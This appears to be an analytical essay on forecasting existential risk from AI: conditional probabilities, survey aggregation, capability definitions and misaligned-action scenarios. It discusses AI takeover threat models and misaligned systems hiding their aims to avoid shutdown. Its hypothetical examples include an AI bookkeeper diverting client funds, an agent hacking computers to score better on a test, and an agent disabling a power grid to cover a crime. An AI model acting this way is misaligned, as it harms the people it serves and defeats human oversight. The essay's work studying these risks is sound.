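Dependence matters in the two alignment steps, which together cut the risk by a factor of eleven. The second 70% is meant to apply if today's methods, chiefly rewarding AI systems for behaviour that people approve of, turn out to produce catastrophic misalignment. Yet one of the author's reasons for optimism at this step is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, the same general technique. Another is that AI systems will help with alignment research, which is less reassuring if the ordinary way of training those systems doesn't work.

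The shutdown step has a similar problem. The author expects near misses because weaker systems with the same aims would try something drastic and fail. But a misaligned system that has already got past the better alignment methods may be unusually good at hiding its aims, and would then give fewer warnings. Moderate changes to two of the figures triple the total risk. Lowering the second alignment figure from 70% to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%, and also lowering the shutdown figure from 60% to 40% brings it to 7.8%.

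### Combining many people's answers

The chain rule holds for one person's probabilities but not necessarily for medians across a group, so the product of the superforecasters' median estimates for each step (0.2%) did not have to match their median estimate of the total probability (1%).

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
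| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **10%** | **9%** |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 1%, but the median forecast that both happen is 9%. A and B both think something will probably block the catastrophe, but they expect it to happen at different steps. Taking the median at each step discards B's high answer at the first and A's at the second, so the product matches only C's forecast. The product can also be too high. If C had answered 90% at both steps, the medians would multiply to 81%, while the median forecast that both happen would still be 9%.

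Froolow, who has a background in health economics, went much further in recombining people's answers. He wrote his essay for a 2022 competition in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, asked for arguments about its estimates of AI risk. He surveyed 42 readers of rationalist and effective altruist websites, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. He dropped the 2070 deadline and separated out-of-control AI from AI that somebody has told to do harm. He then averaged the answers to each step and multiplied the averages, which gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that somebody builds AGI.

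Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each multiplied one randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first question by another's answer to the second, and so on. About half of the resulting forecasts were below 3%, while around one in twenty was 50% or higher. He summarized them as 1.6%. He explained that one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%, with a small chance that we live in a very dangerous one.

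One objection concerns how Froolow summarizes his simulations. His 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds: he converted each simulated probability to odds, averaged the logarithms, and converted back. If the simulations represent worlds we might be living in, as his conclusion assumes, then by the law of total probability the overall risk is their plain average, though there are arguments for using the geometric mean to combine different experts' forecasts. For example, if there is a 90% chance of a world where the risk is 1% and a 10% chance of a world where it is 90%, the overall risk is 9.9%, but the geometric mean of odds is about 2%. The plain average of Froolow's simulations is 9.6%.

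Another objection is that random mixing removes the correlation between one person's answers. For example, an optimist might give 10% for each of six steps and a pessimist 99%, for totals of one in a million and 94%. If a computer picks each step's answer from one of them at random, 89% of the mixed forecasts come out below 1%, because two of the optimist's answers are enough to bring the total that low. Hardly any of the mixed forecasts resemble what either person believes.

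In reply to a commenter, Froolow calculated what happens when each respondent's answers stay together.

| | Answers mixed at random | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Plain average | 9.6% | 17.3% |

A plain average of what the respondents believed is 17.3%, close to the 18.7% Froolow started with. He replied that the correlations between answers were mostly modest, and that an error of about half was tolerable when people disagree by factors of ten. That may be a fair defence of the mixing alone, but the choice of average makes a much larger difference, and the headline figure depends on both.

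The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. Respondents who called themselves experts differed substantially from the others on only one step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. The experts put the chance that containment would fail at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about the disempowerment step.

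Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, also wrote in response to the Future Fund. He modelled the dependence between steps directly with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event has a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. One cause can therefore affect several later steps, as the hard world did in the earlier example. Pilditch took most of his inputs from published estimates and added some conditional probabilities that earlier models had left out. The network gave these chances of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI.

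| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming nothing about when AGI arrives | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
| Assuming AGI is built by 2070 | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |

Pilditch's 1.68% is close to Froolow's 1.6% only by coincidence. Froolow's figure is conditional on AGI and has no deadline, while Pilditch's has a deadline and includes futures where nobody builds AGI in time. The nearest equivalent to Froolow's figure in Pilditch's results is 11.22%.

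A network also does not make its inputs reliable. Pilditch, who disclaims expertise in AI, illustrates the method with a toy case. He supposes a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if it is, which gives a 24% chance that it gets built. He then adds a 60% chance that people have a strong incentive to build AGI. If it is feasible, they build it 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without. The chance that it gets built is now 17%, and he treats the original 24% as an overestimate caused by ignoring incentives. But the new numbers imply a 56% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI, down from 80%. The total fell because the two sets of guesses contradict each other. A forecaster who considered incentives from the start would have said 56% and got 17% without the network.

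Networks can help expose contradictions of this kind, but each extra yes-or-no cause of an event doubles the number of probabilities that someone has to guess for it.

### Routes that skip a step

The forecaster who gave the 2.6% estimate sees about an 8% chance, three times as high, that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment by routes outside that chain. When Carlsmith added his percentage point or two for cases outside the premises, he was thinking of developers who build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, deploy them by accident, or get alignment wrong even though it is easy. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

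Lifland argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But safety requires that no developer ever releases a system that would. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing one, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. Lifland compared the problem to a board game in which players aim for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, such a position might be an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, with safe AI systems policing the rest. He gave a 30% chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises hold and a 35–40% chance of existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

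Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems is important, but objected that forecasting a good future in general would involve misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland conceded that those were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Listing alternative routes can inflate a forecast just as listing required steps can shrink it, an error that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* calls a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Ten routes at 5% each give a total probability of 50% if no two can happen together, about 40% if they are independent, and 5% if all ten happen in exactly the same futures. Lifland's developers would probably share training methods and blind spots, so the figure for independent routes is too high for them.

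Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, provide a way to add omitted routes without counting anything twice. They write C for a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E for an existential outcome, by which they mean human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three, given C. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

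This formula is the law of total probability with two branches, so it holds however the underlying causes interact. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assign numbers, but if P(C) were 10% and Q were 80%, the first term would be 2%. Adding a 1% chance that humans gradually lose their influence without a disaster would raise the total from 2% to 3%.

Carlsmith's chain has no second term, because his fourth premise requires at least a trillion dollars of damage and he thought practically any story ending in existential catastrophe would involve that much. This seems right for an AI that seizes power by force, but it is much less obvious for a slow transfer of authority that makes people richer.

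Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a safety measure by Q alone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 futures contain a catastrophe and humanity recovers in 90 of those, so Q is 90%. A new safeguard then prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and two of the ten from which humanity would not have recovered. Humanity recovers in 30 of the remaining 38, so Q drops to 79%, but existential risk falls from ten futures in 1,000 to eight.

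*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, classifies the ways humanity could survive instead of the steps to catastrophe. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The 2025 essay's five steps fit this scheme closely.

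Starting from survival makes it harder to overlook a route to disaster, because AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. But the probability that all four fail is again a product of conditional probabilities, and moderate estimates lower it as before. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6% risk of destruction, while someone who gives each 10% gets 66%. The failures can also still share a cause: if alignment is so hard that powerful AI has dangerous goals, those goals may also be hard to detect.

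## The capability question: given what kind of AI, by when

Every chain of probabilities described so far starts with a certain kind of AI. Carlsmith's starts with APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, and the 2025 essay's starts with somebody building superintelligent agents, with no date specified. All the later probabilities depend on this starting condition, so two forecasters who picture different kinds of AI can disagree at every step without noticing why.

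### What the condition has to fix

A usable condition specifies how capable the AI is, whether it merely exists or people are using it, when it arrives, and how long afterwards the outcome can happen and still count.

Capability includes cost and reliability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a survey of economists and AI experts, counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as humans do today, so a system that writes excellent software one time in three would not qualify.

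*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, distinguishes technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. The difference between capability and deployment matters because a system that one laboratory keeps on its own computers can do damage in fewer ways than the same system running banks and power grids. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to consider only what AI can do, because regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

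The probability of catastrophe by a fixed date depends partly on how long AGI has existed by then. Suppose the risk is 1% a year once AGI exists. If AGI arrives in 2040, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is 26%, but if it arrives in 2068, the chance is only 2%. A forecaster asked for the risk by 2070 "given AGI by 2070" has to average over the possible arrival dates, so one who expects AGI late in the period will give a lower answer than one who expects it early, even if they agree on how dangerous AGI is. Counting from the arrival of the technology avoids this problem. Christiano did this in 2023, when he gave probabilities for the ten years after people build powerful AI.

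### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and APS systems

Forecasters use several terms for advanced AI, and these set very different standards. One definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel's definition appears in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), and the table lists it with three others.

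| Term | What the AI can do | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| APS system (Carlsmith) | Outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Makes plans and understands power; need only be feasible to build |
| AGI (Sarma and colleagues) | Do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans, in many fields | None about pursuing goals or changing the economy |
| AGI (LEAP) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
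| High-level machine intelligence | Outperform humans at every task | None about deployment |

In surveys of AI researchers, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that outperform humans at every task. Respondents expect the full automation of all occupations to come decades later.

A probability of catastrophe that assumes one kind of AI can't simply be used for another. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80% and of AGI at 40%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 800 would have APS systems and 400 would have AGI. Suppose every future with AGI also has APS systems, and catastrophe follows in 40 of the 400 futures with AGI and in 8 of the 400 with APS systems but no AGI. (These catastrophe figures are invented.) The risk given AGI is 10%, while the risk given APS systems is 48 in 800, or 6%. Someone who multiplied the 10% by the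 80% chance of APS systems would get a total risk of 8% instead of the correct 4.8%. To convert one figure into the other, a forecaster needs the risk in futures that have one kind of AI without the other.

In 2023, a project that had turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive probability model held a workshop about it. Most existing forecasts were about AGI, and the participants doubted that they could easily adapt these to APS systems. Some definitions of AGI would include a system that matches humans at every task that takes under a minute of thought, but such a system might have almost none of the planning ability that makes an APS system dangerous. Researchers also disagreed about which would come first. Kokotajlo had argued that APS systems might arrive before AGI, while Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, expected them after it.

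Some researchers define transformative AI, another common term, entirely by its effects, which could be very rapid economic growth or enormous destruction. Under such a definition, a large enough AI catastrophe would show that transformative AI had arrived. Assuming transformative AI therefore partly assumes catastrophe, which raises the conditional probability.

Even with a fixed definition, the order in which abilities develop can affect the risk. The workshop participants thought systems that understand power before they can plan well might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would be a useful warning. Systems that acquire dangerous technical skills before either of those abilities might design and release a biological weapon without any long-term plan.

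### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

LEAP describes three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030, and panelists choose the best match.

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere humans can.
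- **Rapid.** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, and that the survey should have offered a scenario in which progress more or less stalls. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey, replied that panelists choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy's reply clarifies which futures count as slow. But Bouchard also worried that such an ambitious lowest option could lead respondents to expect more progress, and only a test with different wording could show whether it does.

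The ninth survey (Wave 9) ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
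| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. Panelists disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become this large, and some expected earlier warnings to prompt protective laws. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage.

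The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the last column also covers the following seventy years. If progress is slow until 2030, AI could still overtake humans in 2045, and a catastrophe in 2060 would count towards the 2%. The risk in a world where AI remains an assistant could therefore be much lower than 2%.

### Why the gap isn't the effect of faster progress

Futures with rapid AI progress probably differ from futures with slow progress in other ways that affect the risk of catastrophe. For example, governments are less likely to have restricted AI development, and companies are more likely to have been racing one another. The fivefold difference in the table therefore doesn't imply that rapid progress itself makes a catastrophe five times as likely, or that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk.

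Suppose that companies race in half of all futures and show restraint in the other half. Suppose also that progress is either rapid or slow, and is usually rapid when companies race and slow when they show restraint. These invented numbers reproduce the experts' 10% and 2% for 2100.

| | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 48 catastrophes in 400 futures (12%) | 6 in 100 (6%) |
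| Restraint | 2 in 100 (2%) | 4 in 400 (1%) |
| **All futures** | **50 in 500 (10%)** | **10 in 500 (2%)** |

In this example, rapid progress causes the risk of catastrophe to double, whether or not companies race. Overall, catastrophe is five times as likely in rapid futures as in slow ones because most of the rapid futures also involve racing, which is dangerous at either speed. If progress were rapid in all 1,000 futures and nothing else changed, there would be 70 catastrophes, compared with 35 if progress were slow in all of them.

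The 10% is still the right figure for someone who learns only that progress has been rapid, because that news is also evidence of racing. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs instead an estimate of how much doing so would change the risk.

The difficulty of alignment is another common cause, and it could bias the comparison in either direction. AI that people can't direct is less useful, and Karger and colleagues count a capability only if the system is as reliable as a human. Rapid progress might therefore be a sign that alignment is going fairly well, at least on tasks where people can check the results. In that case, the fivefold gap would understate the danger of speed itself. But if developers are moving quickly because they skip safety work, the gap would overstate that danger.

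Some of the gap is probably causal. Some panelists wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. Karger and colleagues are more explicit about a similar comparison for employment, warning that worlds with rapid and slow progress differ in more than AI capabilities, so the difference between them is not a clean causal estimate.

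Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions about policy choices, because a government can't learn from a bare probability what its decisions would change. But a policy can also be a sign that the risk is high. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government would be most likely to do this after seeing something alarming, so the risk given a restriction could be higher than the risk without one, even if every restriction made people safer. A question about the policy's effect should ask forecasters to compare two futures that are identical until the government decides.

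### Averaging over the scenarios

By the law of total probability, a coherent unconditional forecast is the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are.

Karger and colleagues collected suitable weights. The economists they surveyed gave average probabilities of 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 has no catastrophe figure for moderate progress, but it presumably lies between the other two. If it were as low as the slow figure for 2100, the unconditional risk would be

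0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 2% + 0.140 × 10% ≈ 3.1%.

If it were as high as the rapid figure, the total would be 6.9%. Someone who accepted these weights and both of the experts' conditional forecasts would therefore be inconsistent if they put the overall risk by 2100 at 1% or 8%. (This combines economists' probabilities with another group's medians, so the range is illustrative and is not the panel's own forecast.)

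Using the panel's own 2025 figures as weights would treat predicted shares of votes as probabilities of scenarios. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should therefore answer 25% for rapid. The Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities and later corrected its wording.

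Karger and colleagues also checked whether each respondent's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether their unconditional economic forecasts were consistent with their conditional ones. They invited respondents with incoherent forecasts to revise their answers, which made little difference to the group results.

Their survey also separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about its economic effects. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about the effects of very capable AI. The largest gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters also came well after the capability step. Agreeing on a capability condition therefore removes one source of disagreement, but perhaps not the main one.

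### A median year that assumes AGI arrives

A date can also depend on a condition that people omit when they quote the date. In Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050. This could easily become the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050", which implies even odds.

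The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% of futures in which AGI does not arrive by 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% accounts for them.

| AGI by | Assuming AGI before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year by which the last column reaches 50%, which is between 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, the median is about 2057 or 2058. The exact year is uncertain because the calculation treats a whole panel's medians as one person's beliefs, but under that treatment it must be later than 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

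If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% given AGI by 2050, then a 50% chance of AGI by that date gives a 5% risk by this route. The panel's answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by then, which lowers the risk to 4%.

### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional forecast with a vague condition. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* clarifies that the claim is about superintelligence built with modern methods, and that the book argues for the claim but not for a particular level of confidence in it.

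The book's claim is conditional on someone building such a system and doesn't include a forecast of whether anyone will. According to Lawfare's review, one question the book leaves open is what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The claim would still stand if governments banned superhuman AI or researchers developed better methods.

"Modern methods" is harder to define. The term could cover any large neural network whose behaviour emerges from training, which would make the book's claim very ambitious. If it covers only the techniques that companies used in 2025, the claim could be true but matter little, because developers keep changing their techniques. If a company built superintelligence using today's networks and a new alignment method, and everyone survived, people could argue about whether the forecast had failed. The 2025 essay against the book avoids some of this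 ambiguity by giving separate probabilities for today's training methods and for more sophisticated alignment methods.

The word "if" can also mislead. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they do. On this reading, the title is false only if somebody builds it and some people survive, which has a probability of 5%. This person could therefore be 95% confident that the title is true while putting the probability of extinction given superintelligence at only 50%. A forecaster should state the conditional probability, because someone can be confident in the if-then sentence simply because they doubt that anyone will build the system.

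### Assuming that nobody tries to prevent a takeover

In a 2023 online discussion of Christiano's estimates, one reader put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that he would give perhaps a 50% chance of AI takeover with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given realistic efforts.

He then corrected the comparison, because the 50% covered only takeover by AI systems that humans build, while the 22% also included takeover by later systems that AI builds. His estimate for human-built systems with realistic preventive efforts was 15%, so those efforts lower the risk by 35 percentage points instead of 28. He added that if nobody ever made any effort to prevent it, takeover would eventually become quite likely, perhaps 80–90%, assuming nothing else went wrong first.

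Christiano warned that making "no effort" "doesn't seem like a fully coherent counterfactual", and that the answer depends heavily on what counts as effort. A company might fix a deceptive AI system because customers won't buy a product that lies to them. When he first gave the 50% estimate, he had allowed for companies making such fixes and for armies and police using AI to enforce existing laws. If those count as efforts to prevent takeover, the "no effort" condition describes a world where developers ignore faults that are costing them money, and it is hard to say what else would be different.

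Christiano was imagining what would happen if people took no precautions in the world as he understands it. *Learning* that people had taken no precautions would also be evidence about how hard AI is to control, because one likely explanation would be that it had turned out to be easy. The probability of takeover after learning this could be well below 50%, even if removing precautions from today's world would make takeover much more likely.

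The reader's 95% had a different problem. The reader explained that it assumed whatever measures people tried were insufficient for the size of the risk, not that people made no effort. This nearly assumes the disaster, since measures are insufficient when they fail to prevent it. The only uncertainty left is whether people survive by luck, so a figure near 100% is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. Christiano still saw a real disagreement behind the two figures, because he was much less sure than the reader that takeover would be a serious problem and hard to fix.

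His 2026 estimate is roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This condition is more practical because it describes how developers might behave, and outsiders could look for evidence that they were doing so. It still needs a definition of "as fast as they can".

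## The misaligned-action question: what the AI does and why

Once forecasters agree on what kind of AI exists and by when, they can estimate the chance of misaligned action, meaning harmful behaviour that neither the developers nor the users intended. People often give a single probability that also covers whether the system has aims its makers did not intend and whether its harmful actions succeed on a large scale. They may also count every disaster involving AI, including those where the AI did exactly what someone told it to do.

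### Aims, actions and success

A system can have an unintended aim without doing any harm. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes two ways such aims arise. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from the one they intended. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it later.

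OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example in which an AI player in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It acted on an unintended aim but harmed nobody. Other aims may never lead to action. For example, a system might be disposed to copy itself onto outside computers but run on a machine with no connection to them.

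A harmful action can also fail. Suppose an AI bookkeeper moves a client's money into an account it controls, and the bank reverses the transfer the next morning. The bookkeeper has acted on an unintended aim and harmed someone, but it is no closer to lasting power.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that advanced systems have seriously unintended aims, a 50% chance that they act on those aims harmfully if so, and a 2% chance that the harmful action then succeeds on a large scale. The overall chances are therefore 60% for unintended aims, 30% for harmful action based on them, and 0.6% for large-scale success. The forecaster could honestly give any of the three when asked how likely "misaligned AI" is. Carlsmith's third premise is mainly about aims, while his fourth requires both harmful action and a trillion dollars of damage, so neither gives the chance of harmful action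 alone.

The probability of harmful action also depends on how many systems and tasks it covers. If an AI system acts harmfully in one task in a million, and companies give it a billion tasks a year, there will be about 1,000 incidents a year. A safeguard that makes such behaviour a hundred times rarer still leaves about ten. In both cases, at least one incident a year is almost certain, even though any particular task is very unlikely to go wrong.

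### Misuse, accident and war

AI can contribute to a disaster without having any unintended aim. The table separates misaligned action from three other causes.

| Cause | Does a person intend harm? | Does the AI pursue an unintended aim? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned action | No | Yes | An AI agent breaks into a company's computers to get a better score on a test |
| Misuse | Yes | No | A terrorist uses an obedient AI to design a pathogen |
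| Accident | No | No | A hospital system misreads a unit and prescribes ten times the right dose |
| War | Yes | No | Two states fight with AI weapons that follow orders |

Nobody intends the harm in an accident either. But an accident differs from misaligned action because the hospital system isn't working towards anything that the overdose would help it achieve.

Competition between states or companies is harder to classify because it can make all four causes more likely without being the immediate cause of harm. A company that rushes to beat a rival might release a system with dangerous aims, a system that malfunctions, or one that criminals can easily use. A forecaster who lists competition as a fifth cause will count some disasters twice.

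Some disasters have mixed causes. A criminal might tell an AI agent to rob a bank, and the agent might shut down a city's power grid to cover its tracks, though the criminal never wanted that. The robbery is misuse, and the blackout is misaligned action. A forecasting question needs a rule for these cases, such as classifying the disaster by whichever part did most of the damage.

The phrase "caused by AI" usually covers all of these. In a survey described below, Clarke and co-authors defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this definition technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that happened because nobody had yet built an aligned AGI to prevent it. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so. One respondent recalled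 being unsure whether to count them.

A catastrophe caused by the absence of AI is odd to include in a forecast of AI risk, but including it makes sense for someone studying everything that could go wrong with decisions about AI. The LEAP panel's phrase "directly caused by AI" would exclude such a catastrophe.

### Bensinger's survey

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the "overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. One was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The other was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

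Forty-four people replied. Their median answers were 20% for too little safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, and the means were about ten points higher. Both questions were unconditional and had no deadline.

The wording about deployers excludes most misuse, since a terrorist's obedient AI does what its deployer wants. But it doesn't separate misaligned action from accident, because a system that malfunctions also fails to do what its deployers intended. The question also measures the loss against what the future could have been, and one respondent was unsure whether to count a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still.

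Respondents' comments show how much the interpretation mattered.

- One answered 50%, but thought 15% was closer to the mark on the most plausible narrow reading. The broader reading could count futures that fall short only because AI never becomes advanced enough.
- Another answered 56% after taking the phrase to mean AI systems doing things that are bad for the future as a whole. Taken literally, the answer would have been 38%, because deployers can have bad intentions, and the future might then be better if their AI didn't carry them out.

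The first person's two answers differ by more than a factor of three, even though their beliefs about AI did not change. The median of 30% therefore mixes different opinions about AI with different readings of the question.

### How Clarke and co-authors divided the catastrophes

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke and co-authors asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the explanation. They sent the survey in August 2020, and 75 researchers replied. The names of the first three scenarios come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an essay by Christiano.

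| Scenario | What happens | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misaligned AI |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future | Misaligned AI |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Misaligned AI |
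| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans | War |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Misuse |

The descriptions include rules to prevent the scenarios from overlapping. Misuse, for example, excludes wars that would not have happened without AI developments. Accidents have no scenario of their own, so respondents would have had to put them under "other scenarios".

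The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The median total for the three misaligned-AI scenarios was 50%, well above the sum of their separate medians (30% to 37.5%). The 50% figure better represents the group's view on misaligned AI as a whole.

The medians were similar, but the researchers disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and co-authors advised readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive.

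### Why a share of catastrophes is not a risk

The 50% in this survey is P(scenario|catastrophe), the share of AI catastrophes that come from misaligned AI, not the chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. The scenarios as worded already include the catastrophe, so P(catastrophe|scenario) would be 100% by definition. To estimate the chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, a forecaster has to define the scenario as only the event that might lead to one, such as AI systems acting harmfully against their developers' wishes.

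Here is an invented set of 1,000 futures, divided so that the events don't overlap.

| Event | Futures | Catastrophes | Chance of catastrophe given the event | Share of all catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned action | 300 | 30 | 10% | 50% |
| War worsened by AI | 20 | 10 | 50% | 17% |
| Misuse | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 8% |
| None of these | 480 | 15 | 3% | 25% |
| **All futures** | **1,000** | **60** | **6%** | **100%** |

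In this example, misaligned action accounts for 50% of catastrophes, but only one in ten cases of misaligned action ends in catastrophe. A war is five times as likely to end in catastrophe, but war accounts for far fewer catastrophes because it is rare. A reader who took the 50% as the probability that misaligned action ends in catastrophe would overestimate that probability by a factor of five.

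Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, converts one figure into the other:

P(catastrophe|event) = P(event|catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(event).

For misaligned action, this gives 0.50 × 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.10. Clarke and co-authors published an estimate of only the first factor. To work out how dangerous misaligned action is, a reader also needs the overall probability of catastrophe and the probability that misaligned action occurs.

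The share of catastrophes caused by misaligned action can also fall while the risk from it stays the same. If researchers realize they have overlooked a route that causes 60 more catastrophes in these 1,000 futures, the share from misaligned action drops from 50% to 25%, but it still causes 30 catastrophes. Clarke and co-authors found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field, but noted that these people might simply have come to think other scenarios relatively more likely.

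### Separate ratings for 24 risks

The estimates for 2025 to 2030 that Scribner charted come from a larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The 272 experts took part between September and November 2025. For each risk in their areas of knowledge, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

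The study's examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. A catastrophe in this study can therefore be much less severe than an existential one. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

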